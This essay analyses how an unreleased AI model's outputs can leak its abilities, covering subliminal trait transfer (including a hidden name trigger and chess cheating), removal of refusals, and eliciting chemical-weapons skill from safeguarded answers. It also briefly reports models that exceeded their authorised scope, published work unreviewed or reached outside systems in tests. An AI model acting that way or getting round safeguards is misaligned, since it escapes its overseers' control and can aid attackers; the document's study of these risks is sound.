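Hard-label distillation needs only text, so outsiders can try it with anything a company publishes. The other methods need a working teacher, so only the developer of an unreleased model can use them, which is a considerable advantage. In experiments by Tang and colleagues, on-policy training passed on a preference in fewer steps than hard labels did. A few hundred texts, reused many times, had about 90% of the effect of 20,000.

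### Released models with unreleased teachers

Anthropic says that leading AI companies routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper versions for customers. A company can do this whether or not it also sells the original model.

In April 2025, Meta released the weights of two Llama 4 models, Scout and Maverick, and said that it had distilled them from Behemoth, a much larger model that was still in training. Meta has not released Behemoth, so people outside the company could download models that had learned from it but could not query it. Measuring how much Behemoth contributed would require comparing Maverick with a version trained without it, and no such comparison seems to be public. There is also no sign that Behemoth had dangerous abilities to pass on.

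A developer can also build a successor directly from an unreleased model's weights. In September 2026, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI reportedly plans to use it as a base for later models. If so, those models will start with all of GPT-6.1 Astra's abilities, and further training will have to remove any that OpenAI doesn't want. OpenAI did not shelve the model over fear of misuse by customers, but a company could also build on a model it had held back for that reason, and that model's abilities would then reach customers under another name.

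OpenAI has run one direct test of training a model on an internal model's outputs. Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, it tested how dangerous someone could make gpt-oss. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) had an internal precursor of OpenAI's o3 model solve hacking exercises, then trained gpt-oss on the successful attempts. gpt-oss didn't get better at hacking, even when it first reworded the solutions to be closer to its own style.

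That is reassuring, but the result may depend more on the student model than on the teacher. gpt-oss had already had extensive training of the same general kind as o3. Most of its failures came from poor time management, clumsy use of tools and giving up too soon, and examples from a few hundred exercises may not be enough to fix those. The result could be different with a weaker student or a teacher further ahead of its student.

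### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Using a teacher model only for harmless subjects may not make distillation safe, because a student can acquire the teacher's traits from unrelated data. Cloud and colleagues found this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. They told a teacher model that it loved owls and had it continue sequences of numbers. After they removed anything that wasn't a number, a student trained on the rest became fonder of owls.

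This worked when teacher and student came from the same base model, but not when they came from different ones, such as GPT-4.1 and a Qwen model. Cloud and colleagues think this is because models with the same starting parameters respond to training in similar ways. A training step that moves the student towards the teacher's numbers therefore tends to move it towards the teacher's other traits.

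A fondness for owls has little potential for misuse. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) tested whether skills and more complicated behaviour can pass the same way.

| What the teacher had | Student's training data | Comparison | Student | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skill at counting letters | 11,000 answers to unrelated instructions | 27.3% (before training) | 59.8% | 95.2% |
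| Habit of answering in French if the prompt has a woman's name | Number sequences | 0% (prompts with men's names) | 23.5% | 95.5% |
| Tendency to cheat at computer chess | Number sequences | 10.9% (before training) | 58.3% | Nearly 100% |

The student could already count letters a little, so Dubiński and colleagues also tested a skill it lacked completely. They taught a teacher to predict the outputs of a small neural network with random parameters. The student learned part of this skill from the teacher's word lists and answers to general questions. Its predictions explained 38% of the variation in the network's outputs, compared with 92% for the teacher and 27% for a simple linear formula. But this required soft labels. A student trained on the same teacher's ordinary text learned the format of the answers and nothing useful about their content.

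Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) attribute it to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that freezes the model and trains a small add-on. In their tests, the effect disappeared when they trained all of the model's parameters. It also depended heavily on context. One student's answers mentioned wolves 50.4% of the time when its instructions matched those from training, but only 12.9% when the researchers left the instructions out, not far above the original 8.9%.

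Tang and colleagues did find the effect without LoRA, though in a model with only 160 million parameters. They also found a much weaker effect between models with different starting parameters, where Cloud and colleagues had not found one. When teacher and student were the same model, 97% of students picked up more of the preference than any control student, with a median gain of 35 percentage points among those students. When the two differed in both starting parameters and the order of their training data, 19% did, with a median gain of under one point.

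There is less evidence of transfer between model families in larger models. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer in either direction between Qwen and OLMo models of about 7 billion parameters. Dubiński and colleagues also found no transfer of letter counting to a student from another family, Nemotron. The student scored 9.5%, against 9.3% for a control, though it reached 80.9% when they taught it the task directly. Transfer may not strictly require a shared starting point, but it seems to depend mostly on one.

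Subliminal learning is mainly a concern for developers, because they can use soft labels and often have several models with a common base. A successor that starts from the unreleased model's weights is the most exposed, but it already inherits the model's abilities directly through those weights. A smaller model that a company trains from scratch, as Meta did with its Llama 4 models, should pick up much less through subliminal learning. An outsider who trains an unrelated model on a published paper has neither a common base nor soft labels. No one has yet shown a dangerous skill passing through harmless data in this way. Dubiński and colleagues describe their results as an existence proof and don't claim that the effect occurs in commercial training.

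### What filtering and safeguards remove

Before releasing a model trained on an unreleased model's outputs, a developer can try to remove the dangerous capabilities it learned from them. Refusal training is the usual method, but it offers very little protection for an open-weight model. Wallace and colleagues trained gpt-oss to comply with unsafe requests, and its refusal rate fell to nearly zero with no loss of capability.

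Another approach is to keep the dangerous knowledge out of the training data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. They first searched the data for terms linked to biological threats, such as "pathogen". In the strictest version, they dropped every document with at least two such terms, about 8% of the main training set. In a milder version, they used a small classifier to find harmless documents among those flagged for the last stage of training, and put them back. The classifier used less than 1% as much computing as training.

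The filtered models did much worse on questions about dual-use biology and about as well as before on everything else. They were also hard to retrain, even when the researchers fine-tuned them for 10,000 steps on up to 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. Earlier safeguards had usually failed within a few hundred steps.

But a filtered model could still use dangerous information when somebody put it in the prompt. If a company filtered a successor's training data but published a sensitive paper by its unreleased model, people could paste the paper into a prompt and the successor could explain it. O'Brien and colleagues found that another technique, which scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful text, helped with this problem. None of their defences stopped an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied it with documents.

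The amount of data a developer removes also seems to matter. OpenAI cut some biology datasets for gpt-oss by only about half, and Wallace and colleagues saw no clear effect. gpt-oss did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a similar OpenAI model whose training data hadn't been cut this way.

A developer that distils from a teacher trained on unfiltered data has to filter the teacher's answers too, or the student will learn from them what the filter removed from the original data. But this kind of filter searches for dangerous subjects, so it isn't designed to remove lists of numbers or, more importantly, ordinary chemistry.

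### Fine-tuning on harmless chemistry

*Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning on Safeguarded Outputs* (Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that training on harmless answers can give a model a dangerous skill. The paper examines whether someone could use a strong model that refuses harmful requests to improve a weak model that doesn't.

The strong model was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the main weak model was a version of the open-weight Llama 3.3 70B modified never to refuse. The researchers filtered out chemicals that might help with weapons, then asked Claude how to make about 5,000 harmless organic chemicals. They fine-tuned Llama on the answers and tested it on eight tasks about producing chemical weapons.

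They report the results as performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (m(F) − m(W)) / (m(S) − m(W))

Here *m* is the score on the test, *W* the weak model before fine-tuning, *F* the same model afterwards and *S* the strong model without its safeguards. Suppose *W* scores 2.0, *F* scores 3.0 and *S* scores 4.5. Fine-tuning has closed 1.0 of the 2.5 points between *W* and *S*, so PGR is 40%. The figure depends on the choice of strong model. If *S* scored 7.0, the same fine-tuned model would have a PGR of only 20%.

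Averaged over the eight tasks, Llama 3.3 70B recovered 38.8% of the gap. The smallest model tested, Llama 3.1 8B, recovered 24.7%.

Kaunismaa and colleagues ran two controls to check that the strong model was responsible for the gains. They trained the weak model on its own answers in one, and on 14 million tokens of open chemistry textbooks in the other, compared with 9.7 million tokens from Claude. Both controls gave small gains at best, and some scores fell. They also kept answers to similar lengths, because graders tend to prefer long ones.

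The teacher's ability made a large difference. When Claude 4 Opus wrote the answers, the same Llama model recovered 71.1% of the gap, still measured to Claude 3.5 Sonnet rather than Opus. On some tasks, more data kept helping up to 10,000 examples, the most tested, while performance on others stopped improving at about 500.

Subject mattered too. The next table shows how much of the gap the model recovered after training on answers from different fields.

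| Subject of the harmless answers | Gap recovered |
|---|---|
| Making organic chemicals | 33.7% |
| Organic chemistry, but not how to make things | 28.6% |
| Biology | 16.9% |
| Inorganic chemistry | 11.2% |
| Making inorganic chemicals | 7.4% |

The answers in all these fields had a similar style, so the student must have learned some chemistry and not just how to sound like Claude.

Claude's safeguards helped only partly. The researchers recovered 50.9% of the gap when they trained on harmful answers, compared with 33.7% when they trained on harmless answers on the closest subject. They also tried a version of Claude with filters so strict that it refused 99.92% of their harmless chemistry questions, but they still recovered 49.0% of the gap by using a different set of harmless questions.

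These scores measure written instructions that nobody tested in a laboratory. Another AI model graded them. It agreed with human experts on 88% of the pairs of answers they compared, but it caught only about half of the mistakes that the researchers planted. One mistake can ruin a chemical procedure, so a model that recovers 39% of the gap in score may provide much less than 39% of the practical help.

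### What a published corpus could teach

Kaunismaa and colleagues had access to Claude. They chose thousands of questions close to their target subject, and when the filters blocked one set, they wrote another. People outside a company can't do this with its unreleased models.

OpenAI's 722 mathematics manuscripts are the largest obvious candidate for training data. If they average 50 pages at 600 tokens a page, they contain about 22 million tokens, more than twice what Claude wrote for the chemistry study, so there is enough text. But mathematics is further from chemical weapons than biology or inorganic chemistry, and training on those subjects recovered only 7% to 17% of the gap. The textbooks in the control were a fixed public corpus on the right subject, and they barely helped. At a guess, the manuscripts would recover at most a tenth of the gap on chemical weapons tasks, and probably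 close to nothing.

The outputs might do more to improve a model's mathematics. Researchers already train student models on public collections of worked reasoning. *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (2025), for example, uses two collections of about 17,000 and 114,000 examples. The reasoning published from unreleased models is tiny by comparison. It consists mainly of one record from the AES work and summaries for ten families of OpenAI's results, and the summaries leave out most of the steps. An outsider could ask a public model to turn the manuscripts into thousands of questions and answers. Training on these might make a student model better at proofs, but that skill is not much use to a criminal.

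No published experiment appears to have trained a model on a fixed set of an unreleased model's outputs and then tested it for dangerous abilities. Anyone with the manuscripts could run this experiment fairly cheaply, and it would be useful even if it showed little or no gain in those abilities.

The estimate would be different for a large dataset on a subject close to a harmful one. Suppose a company had its unreleased model write 10,000 detailed procedures for making harmless organic chemicals, and published them to help chemists. Outsiders would have roughly what Kaunismaa's team had, without needing access to the model, because the company would have picked the right questions for them. They might recover a third of the gap or more. Each procedure would pass a safety review, since the danger comes from having thousands of them together.

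### Distillation campaigns

Companies that want the abilities of another company's model will work hard to get access to it. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of secretly distilling Claude, using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. It attributed over 13 million of these exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the three companies used resellers that run large networks of accounts and replace any that get banned.

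The prompts targeted specific skills, such as coding and using software tools, and some asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. MiniMax evidently valued access to the latest model, which it could not query before the release.

The numbers have since grown. Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) reports that Anthropic now accuses at least seven companies of secretly using Claude and attributes more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba alone. In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI made similar accusations in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026).

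Outsiders can't check most of these accusations because the accusers, who are commercial rivals or the US government, haven't published their logs. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* notes that Moonshot has denied developing its models through distillation. It also reports newer claims from anonymous sources that DeepSeek and Moonshot relied heavily on GPT-6 Astra's outputs, but calls these claims unverified.

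The models that Anthropic and the agencies name as targets, from Claude 3.7 to Claude Fable 5, were open to customers. If the accusations are broadly right, the campaigns are evidence about direct access and a poor example of leakage from published outputs. They are also a fairly strong sign that distillers don't think published outputs are enough.

The NSA, CISA and FBI say that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, an open-weight model. Fable 5 is the public version of the restricted Mythos 5. So even if a company restricts the full version of a model, some of its abilities can end up in a model that anyone can download, because others can train on the version the company sells. The same could happen with a released successor trained on an unreleased model's outputs.

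Safeguards on the public version do seem to hinder distillation. According to CNN Chile's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de copiar su inteligencia artificial*, Anthropic says Zhipu, the company behind the GLM models, tried to distil hacking skills from Fable 5 while developing GLM-5.3. Zhipu reportedly found that the safeguards degraded its efforts and switched to an older Claude model and another company's model. Anthropic also says newer defences have cut distillation of its models by 90% to 99%.

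It isn't clear how well distilled models perform compared with the originals. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, quotes a White House memorandum from April which claims that distilled models "do not replicate the full performance of the original". He thinks this was true until recently but no longer always holds, and gives the hacking ability of GLM 5.1 as an example. Both could be right, because distillation is usually only part of a model's training, and good additional training by the developer can make a distilled model better than the original at some tasks.

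Distillers can also buy conversations that other customers have had with a model. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) describes this as harder to stop than direct attacks. It is also closer than direct attacks to training on published outputs, since the buyer didn't choose the questions. An unreleased model has no customer conversations to buy, but a restricted model has partners whose logs could be valuable.

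H.R. 8283, a bill that a House committee passed unanimously in April, would punish foreign groups for acquiring a model's capabilities without authorisation, according to the Washington think tank CNAS (2026). The bill would presumably not cover training on a paper that a company has put on its own website.

### Measuring what a released model adds

The gpt-oss study is still a useful example of how to test a model before publishing its weights. Wallace and colleagues assumed that a skilled attacker would spend millions of dollars on computing to make the model as dangerous as possible, and did this themselves. They first removed its refusals. For biology, they trained it to search the web and gave it expert data, including laboratory protocols with deliberate errors for it to find. For hacking, they trained it on 264 exercises from security competitions.

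OpenAI compared the retrained gpt-oss with o3, which it had rated below its "High" threshold for dangerous capability, and with the best open-weight models of the time. In biology, the retrained model scored below o3 on most of OpenAI's tests and slightly above the other open-weight models on some of them. In hacking, it never beat o3, and it solved none of the simulated network attacks without hints. OpenAI concluded that releasing gpt-oss would add little to what people could already download, and released it.

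If anything, the comparison overstated the risk of gpt-oss relative to the other open-weight models, because they didn't get the same dangerous training. But the researchers had limited data and used fairly simple tools, so a determined attacker might have made gpt-oss more dangerous than they did.

Open-weight models have improved a lot since then. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government centre CAISI, rates the open-weight model's hacking ability as similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, which managed one Firefox exploit in the N-day study. By August, open-weight models had advanced again with GLM-5.3, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai, as Zhipu is known abroad, acknowledged that it wouldn't be able to control how people used or modified the model once its weights were public.

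A company that repeated OpenAI's comparison now would be measuring against much more dangerous models, so its own model could add nothing by that standard and still give an attacker real help. Wallace and colleagues warned that a series of releases, each only slightly better than the last, could reach a dangerous level.

The study also wasn't designed to measure how much of a released model's ability came from an unreleased teacher. A developer could measure this by adapting the control that Dubiński and colleagues used for letter counting. They trained a second student on the same 11,000 prompts, but with answers from the ordinary base model. Its score stayed at 26.6%, while the student trained on the specialist's answers improved. A developer could train two copies of a planned release, one on its unreleased model's answers and one on answers from its best public model, and give both the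 same dangerous-capability tests. The difference between their scores would be the unreleased teacher's contribution. Training two full-sized models would be expensive, but a small student would probably be enough to reveal a large effect.

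## How much exposure flows through outputs rather than access

None of the studies of individual channels, from bug reports to distillation, estimates what share of misuse exposure comes through a model's outputs rather than direct access. Shevlane and Dafoe list most of the factors needed for such an estimate but give no numbers. A rough calculation can still show which factors matter most, and fairly good measurements now exist for one of them, the counterfactual window.

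### An illustrative calculation

For a single artifact:

exposure = chance of misuse per month × harm × counterfactual window in months

The chance that a research output is misused is the chance that a hostile actor obtains it and can use it. Adding these chances across all of a model's research outputs gives the model's exposure through outputs, which can then be compared with its exposure through direct access by customers, employees and thieves.

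The following numbers are invented. Suppose a model produces five artifacts in four months. Each has a 1% chance of misuse per month, would cause 50 units of harm if misused, and comes out two months before outsiders could have obtained the same result. Each artifact then contributes 0.01 × 50 × 2 = 1 unit of exposure, for a total of 5.

Suppose a model's research outputs create 5 units of exposure. If the company also sells the model, direct access might add 100 units, so outputs would account for about 5% of the total. If the company keeps the model internal, only employees and thieves can query it, which might add 1 unit. Outputs would then account for 5 of 6 units, or 83%, but total exposure would be 94% lower than if the company sold the model.

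Outputs can make up most of the exposure at a company that has made itself much safer. Their share is also a poor policy target, because it can fall when security gets worse. If a company has 5 units of exposure through outputs and 1 through access, weaker security might raise the access figure to 5. The outputs' share would then fall from 83% to 50%, while total exposure would rise from 6 units to 10.

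For simplicity, the example keeps outputs at 5 units in both cases. They should be lower when the model is for sale, because customers could produce many of the same results themselves.

### When the total stops being small

The total stays small only if no single artifact is disastrous, the model doesn't stay internal for long, and the company publishes a modest amount. The next table changes one assumption at a time, again with invented numbers.

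| Scenario | Access | Outputs | Total | Outputs' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released | 100 | 5 | 105 | 5% |
| Internal | 1 | 5 | 6 | 83% |
| Internal, plus one catastrophic artifact | 1 | 105 | 106 | 99% |
| Internal for three times as long | 3 | 45 | 48 | 94% |
| Internal, with 20 times as many artifacts | 1 | 100 | 101 | 99% |

The catastrophic artifact has only a 0.1% chance of misuse per month but would cause 50,000 units of harm if misused. Over two months, it adds 100 units of expected harm, as much as direct access to the released model. The most obvious example is a design for a dangerous virus. Releasing the model wouldn't avoid this problem, since customers might get it to produce such a design.

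Exposure through outputs grows faster than the length of the internal period. If a company publishes at a steady rate, tripling the period to a year triples both the number of artifacts and how long the average artifact stays ahead of what outsiders can do, so exposure through outputs grows ninefold, from 5 to 45 units. Exposure through access to a released model would only triple, to 300 units, so keeping the model internal would still be much safer. Outputs would create as much exposure as access only if the company kept the model internal for nearly seven years, and rivals would catch up long before then.

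Automated research could greatly increase the number of artifacts. Twenty times as many would create about as much total exposure as releasing the original model, if attackers could use them all. That is doubtful because attackers have limited time, although they could use a public model to find the useful ones.

### How long results stay ahead

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and published some of its findings the same day. Fable 5 came out 63 days later, on 9 June (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*). For someone who wanted help with mathematics or ordinary programming, the counterfactual window was therefore about nine weeks at most.

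The wait was probably longer for attackers. Fable 5's safeguards block responses in high-risk areas of cybersecurity and biology, and the weaker Opus 4.8 answers most of those requests instead. An attacker who can't get around the safeguards has to wait for an open-weight model to catch up.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates that open-weight models lagged the best closed models by an average of four months between January and May 2026. Its previous estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months. Epoch compares models on an index that combines many benchmarks. It counts an open model as caught up unless the closed model is significantly better, which is a fairly generous test. If the open model has to score higher, the estimated lag is six months.

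The lag seems to be somewhat longer for hacking. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimates it at four to seven months in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* On short tasks, GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026, did about as well as closed models released four months earlier. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a model released almost seven months earlier. AISI gives the short tasks more weight because it has many more of them. It had measured a lag of six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025.

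Later estimates of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones differ by subject. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry estimated in October that GLM-5.3 scored as well in cyber as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) found a much shorter lag in general ability. On 3 December, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind.

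These estimates measure the lag from the date a closed model becomes public. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so the window for an unreleased model's results can be longer than the published lag.

Raschka's figures also provide a rough check for Mythos-class models. When Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out on 4 November, the model had a higher general score than Fable 5. That was 148 days after Fable 5's release and 211 days after the announcement of Mythos Preview. If Fable 5 is about as capable as Mythos Preview, then anyone could download a model of similar general ability within seven months of the announcement.

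Models with similar general scores can differ in hacking ability. The Decoder reports that in a joint test by AISI and its US counterpart, CAISI, the earlier Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but was well behind the leading US models on offensive cyber tasks. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from helping with exploits. AISI also warns that its estimate doesn't predict when open-weight models will match the large jump made by Mythos Preview.

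The lag could grow or shrink. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggests that it could grow to nine months, because Chinese developers are losing access to chips and US companies have made distillation harder. A slowdown by the leading companies would give open-weight developers time to catch up. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic says no immediate threat uncovered by encryption flaws*, Anthropic's chief executive said in early December that the company had postponed training its next leading model by at least six weeks.

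The window is probably the factor that matters least. Most of these estimates fall between two and nine months, a range that changes the exposure by a factor of four or five. By comparison, a working virus design could cause many thousands of times more harm than a weak attack on a cipher.

### When publishing helps attackers more than defenders

An artifact can also prevent harm, so the calculation should subtract the harm it helps defenders avoid. If defenders gain more than attackers, the artifact lowers total exposure.

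Shevlane and Dafoe argue that disclosing software flaws often helps defenders more than attackers, because patches are quick to write and spread, and attackers have a fair chance of finding the flaws themselves.

These conditions often don't hold outside software. In 2003, a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key. The only complete fix was to replace the master-key system, which is expensive and inconvenient. Disclosure favors attackers even more with nuclear weapons, because a centrifuge blueprint helps someone make a bomb but doesn't help anyone defend against one. Designs for biological agents that have no vaccine or treatment raise the same problem.

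An unreleased model could also widen the range of people who benefit from a publication. The most capable attackers normally gain little because they could make the discovery themselves. In Shevlane and Dafoe's "Einstein case", only a handful of the world's best scientists could have made the discovery, so even very capable attackers gain from reading about it. In their "script kiddie" case, a ready-made exploit is so easy to use that people with very little skill gain too. A working exploit for a flaw that only an unreleased model could find would combine both cases, so almost any attacker could benefit from it.

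Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research harms security in a significant fraction of cases. Their main reason is that AI misuse often exploits social habits that nobody can patch, such as trusting a familiar voice on the telephone. So far, unreleased models have mostly produced mathematics and found software flaws. This reason applies to few of those results, so their argument about available defences is more useful here.

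### The case that outputs are a minor risk

An attacker usually needs help with many steps. A customer can ask a model about all of them, but few published results cover more than one.

A company can also spend weeks reviewing a result before publishing it and can consult outside experts, whereas a filter on a public model has to allow or block each request almost immediately. If the company isn't sure that the result is safe, it can delay publication.

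On 30 November, Anthropic published four papers on lattice-based encryption. It said that unreleased Claude models found the results, in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Says It Found A Theoretical Way To Crack Encryption* (2026). One paper describes a faster way for quantum computers to attack some of the mathematical problems behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two cryptographic standards designed to resist such computers. But the method is faster only for keys much larger than anyone uses, and Anthropic tried and failed to turn it into a practical attack. It then showed drafts to outside cryptographers and the US government before publishing.

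In NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026), three independent researchers called the attack completely impractical. It would need a quantum computer with more atoms than the observable universe contains. According to Martin's *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (2026), the other three papers support the security of lattice-based encryption. The release therefore probably helped defenders more than attackers. The company may have been too careful. Rumours spread for two weeks before the release, including false claims that someone had broken RSA, the encryption method used across the internet. Toby Murray of the University of Melbourne told the Science Media Centre that there was little reason to keep such a result secret for so long.

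The alleged distillation campaigns against Claude also suggest that access is much more useful than published papers, since companies would hardly go to such trouble otherwise. Nobody has publicly documented, from start to finish, a case of someone using an ordinary model to build an attack from a restricted model's finding. Attackers don't usually explain their methods, so some cases may have gone unnoticed, but a large effect should have left some trace by now.

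### The case that outputs will dominate

If companies keep their best models internal, hardly anyone outside can query them, so most of the remaining exposure will come through outputs. As the calculation shows, this exposure could still be very small. The case for serious concern depends on it growing.

Automated research could produce results much faster than people can check them. Anthropic had four lattice papers to review and could give each a lot of attention. OpenAI published 722 manuscripts at once, and specialists struggled to work through them even after publication. A company that produced thousands of results a month would need models to review most of them, and those models would have to recognise dangers that experts might not yet understand. Some results may also get out without any review, as PowerCool did.

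Even careful review can't always remove hints that could help an attacker. Anthropic says its lattice result lowers its long-term confidence in the kind of lattice that both standards use, and calls the result a limited signal that someone could find weaknesses there in future. This helps people choose encryption, but a well-funded attacker can also learn from it where to look.

Attackers are also getting better at using what companies publish. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises an October report in which the open-weight model GLM-5.3 produced working exploits, at about $1,000 each, from Firefox fixes that were public but not yet in a release. Better public models make it more likely that someone can use an artifact, but they also shorten the time until that person could manage without it.

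The argument that outputs are fixed doesn't apply to models trained on an unreleased model's outputs, which strengthens the case further. In chemistry experiments by Kaunismaa and colleagues, training a weaker model on harmless answers from a stronger one recovered more than a third of the performance gap. If a successor reaches millions of customers, even a modest inherited ability could add more exposure than all the papers the company publishes.

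Events so far fit the view that outputs are a minor source of exposure somewhat better than the view that they will dominate. The evidence for the second view is mostly about what could happen when companies automate much more of their research, and it is strongest for trained models. Both views could be right at different times, since outputs could add little exposure in 2026 but a great deal once companies publish far more.

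### Measuring the difference

The two views differ mainly on how much an unreleased model's outputs help attackers compared with access to the model itself. In the invented example, outputs cause 5 units of exposure and access to the released model causes 100, so outputs cause 5% as much exposure as access. An experiment could measure the actual ratio.

Evaluators would give the same set of safe test tasks to three groups:

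- one with the best public model;
- one with the same public model and everything the company has published from its unreleased model;
- one with the unreleased model itself, without safeguards.

If *P*, *A* and *D* are the success rates of these groups, in that order, then the fraction of the benefit of access that outputs provide is:

(*A* − *P*) / (*D* − *P*)

Suppose the public model succeeds on 20% of tasks alone and 23% with the published outputs, while direct access to the unreleased model gives 80%. The outputs provide 3 of the 60 percentage points gained from access, or 5%. This measure resembles performance gap recovered, but it includes people or agents who only read the outputs, and the company has already chosen what they can read.

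Evaluators should choose tasks that attackers would want to do, without first looking at what the company has published. If they picked tasks that matched the published results, they would greatly overstate how much the outputs help. They could repeat the test whenever a better public model came out. Once the new model did as well alone as the old one had done with the outputs, those outputs would no longer give attackers much of an advantage.

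Cybersecurity is the easiest field to start with, because evaluators can run hundreds of automated attempts on simulated networks. Biology would need a larger version of Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial. In either field, the developer would have to take part, since only the developer can give evaluators access to the unreleased model.

A low average success rate wouldn't rule out a single catastrophic output, because one among thousands would barely change the average. To estimate that risk, evaluators would also have to look at the most dangerous outputs individually, including those the company decided not to publish.

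## Deciding what to release, and how

A company whose unreleased model has produced a dangerous result has other options besides publishing it in full or withholding it entirely. It can delay publication, leave out the method, show the details only to vetted readers, or prove that it has the result without revealing it. All of these options require someone to recognise the danger first.

### Review and delay

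Review before publication works best when a single document is dangerous on its own, as a working exploit is. It is much worse at catching documents that are dangerous only as a collection, such as a large set of individually harmless chemistry procedures that could be used to train a model to help with weapons.

Review also fails when a model can publish a result before anyone reviews it, as OpenAI's model did when it posted PowerCool to GitHub. A company that wants to review its model's work first has to make sure the model can't publish it alone. In August, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that OpenAI was tightening network access and permissions across its research systems, after an unreleased model had reached outside systems during a cyber test.

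Delaying publication helps if defenses improve in the meantime. Software users can install a patch, and DNA synthesis companies can update their screening. But for a virus with no vaccine in development, a few months' delay achieves very little. An AI company could also wait until public models can produce the same result. Publishing would then give attackers nothing new, but defenders would have lost their head start.

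The best-known delay at an AI company seems to have had commercial motives. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its scientists to publish. The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) says the report relied on seven current and former DeepMind scientists. According to an extract in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025), "strategic" papers on generative AI must wait six months, and researchers often have to convince several colleagues that a paper is worth publishing. One researcher couldn't imagine the company today releasing its papers on the transformer, the design behind modern language models.

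A six-month delay meant to protect Google's lead could also reduce misuse, because open-weight models take about that long to catch up with closed ones. But a rule that delays papers based on their commercial value may let through a dangerous result that no competitor wants.

### Publishing a result without its method

A company can announce what its model achieved and keep the method private, as Anthropic did with its attack on the LEA cipher. This removes most of the data hazard but leaves an idea hazard. Readers also have to trust the company because they can't check the method.

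Managed access deals with the trust problem for a small group. For example, the IBBIS scheme for redesigned proteins lets approved specialists examine the details. Managed access suits results that only a few experts need. It works less well for software flaws, because the fix has to go to everyone and reveals the flaw.

A zero-knowledge proof goes further. It lets anyone check a claim about a secret without learning the secret.

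### Google's zero-knowledge proof

On 31 March 2026, Google used such a proof to announce a method that would let future quantum computers use fewer resources to break elliptic-curve cryptography, which protects Bitcoin, Ethereum and much of the web's traffic. Human researchers found the method, but a company would face the same choice if an unreleased model had found it.

A quantum circuit is a sequence of operations on qubits, the quantum counterpart of bits. In *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly*, Babbush and Neven (2026) describe two circuits for the attack. One needs under 1,200 error-corrected qubits and 90 million Toffoli gates, the operations that largely determine how long the attack takes. The other needs under 1,450 qubits and 70 million gates. They estimate that a machine with fewer than 500,000 physical qubits, about a twentieth of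 earlier estimates, could run either circuit in minutes. Nobody has built a machine that could run the attack.

*Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, 2026) explains why it gives the resources a quantum attack would require but not the circuits. If people overestimate what an attack requires, they may put off moving to safer cryptography. But the circuits would help attackers, and cryptocurrencies are hard to fix. Some coins can never move to a safer system because their owners have lost the keys.

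*We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026), a post from the security firm Trail of Bits, explains zero-knowledge proofs with a program that adds two secret numbers and gets 5. The proof shows that the program ran and returned 5, but does not reveal whether the numbers were 2 and 3 or 1 and 4.

In Google's proof, the secret input is the circuit, and the program tests it:

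1. The program uses the circuit's own data to generate 9,024 test inputs, so Google can't simply pick ones that the circuit handles well.
2. It runs the circuit on each input and checks the answer. The task is point addition, the most expensive step in the attack.
3. It counts the qubits and gates and confirms that they are below the stated limits.

Anyone can verify the proof without seeing the circuit. Unlike a published hash, the proof also shows that the hidden circuit works. Babbush and colleagues acknowledge that the proof reveals two general features of the design, but both were already common in published attacks.

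### How long the secret lasted

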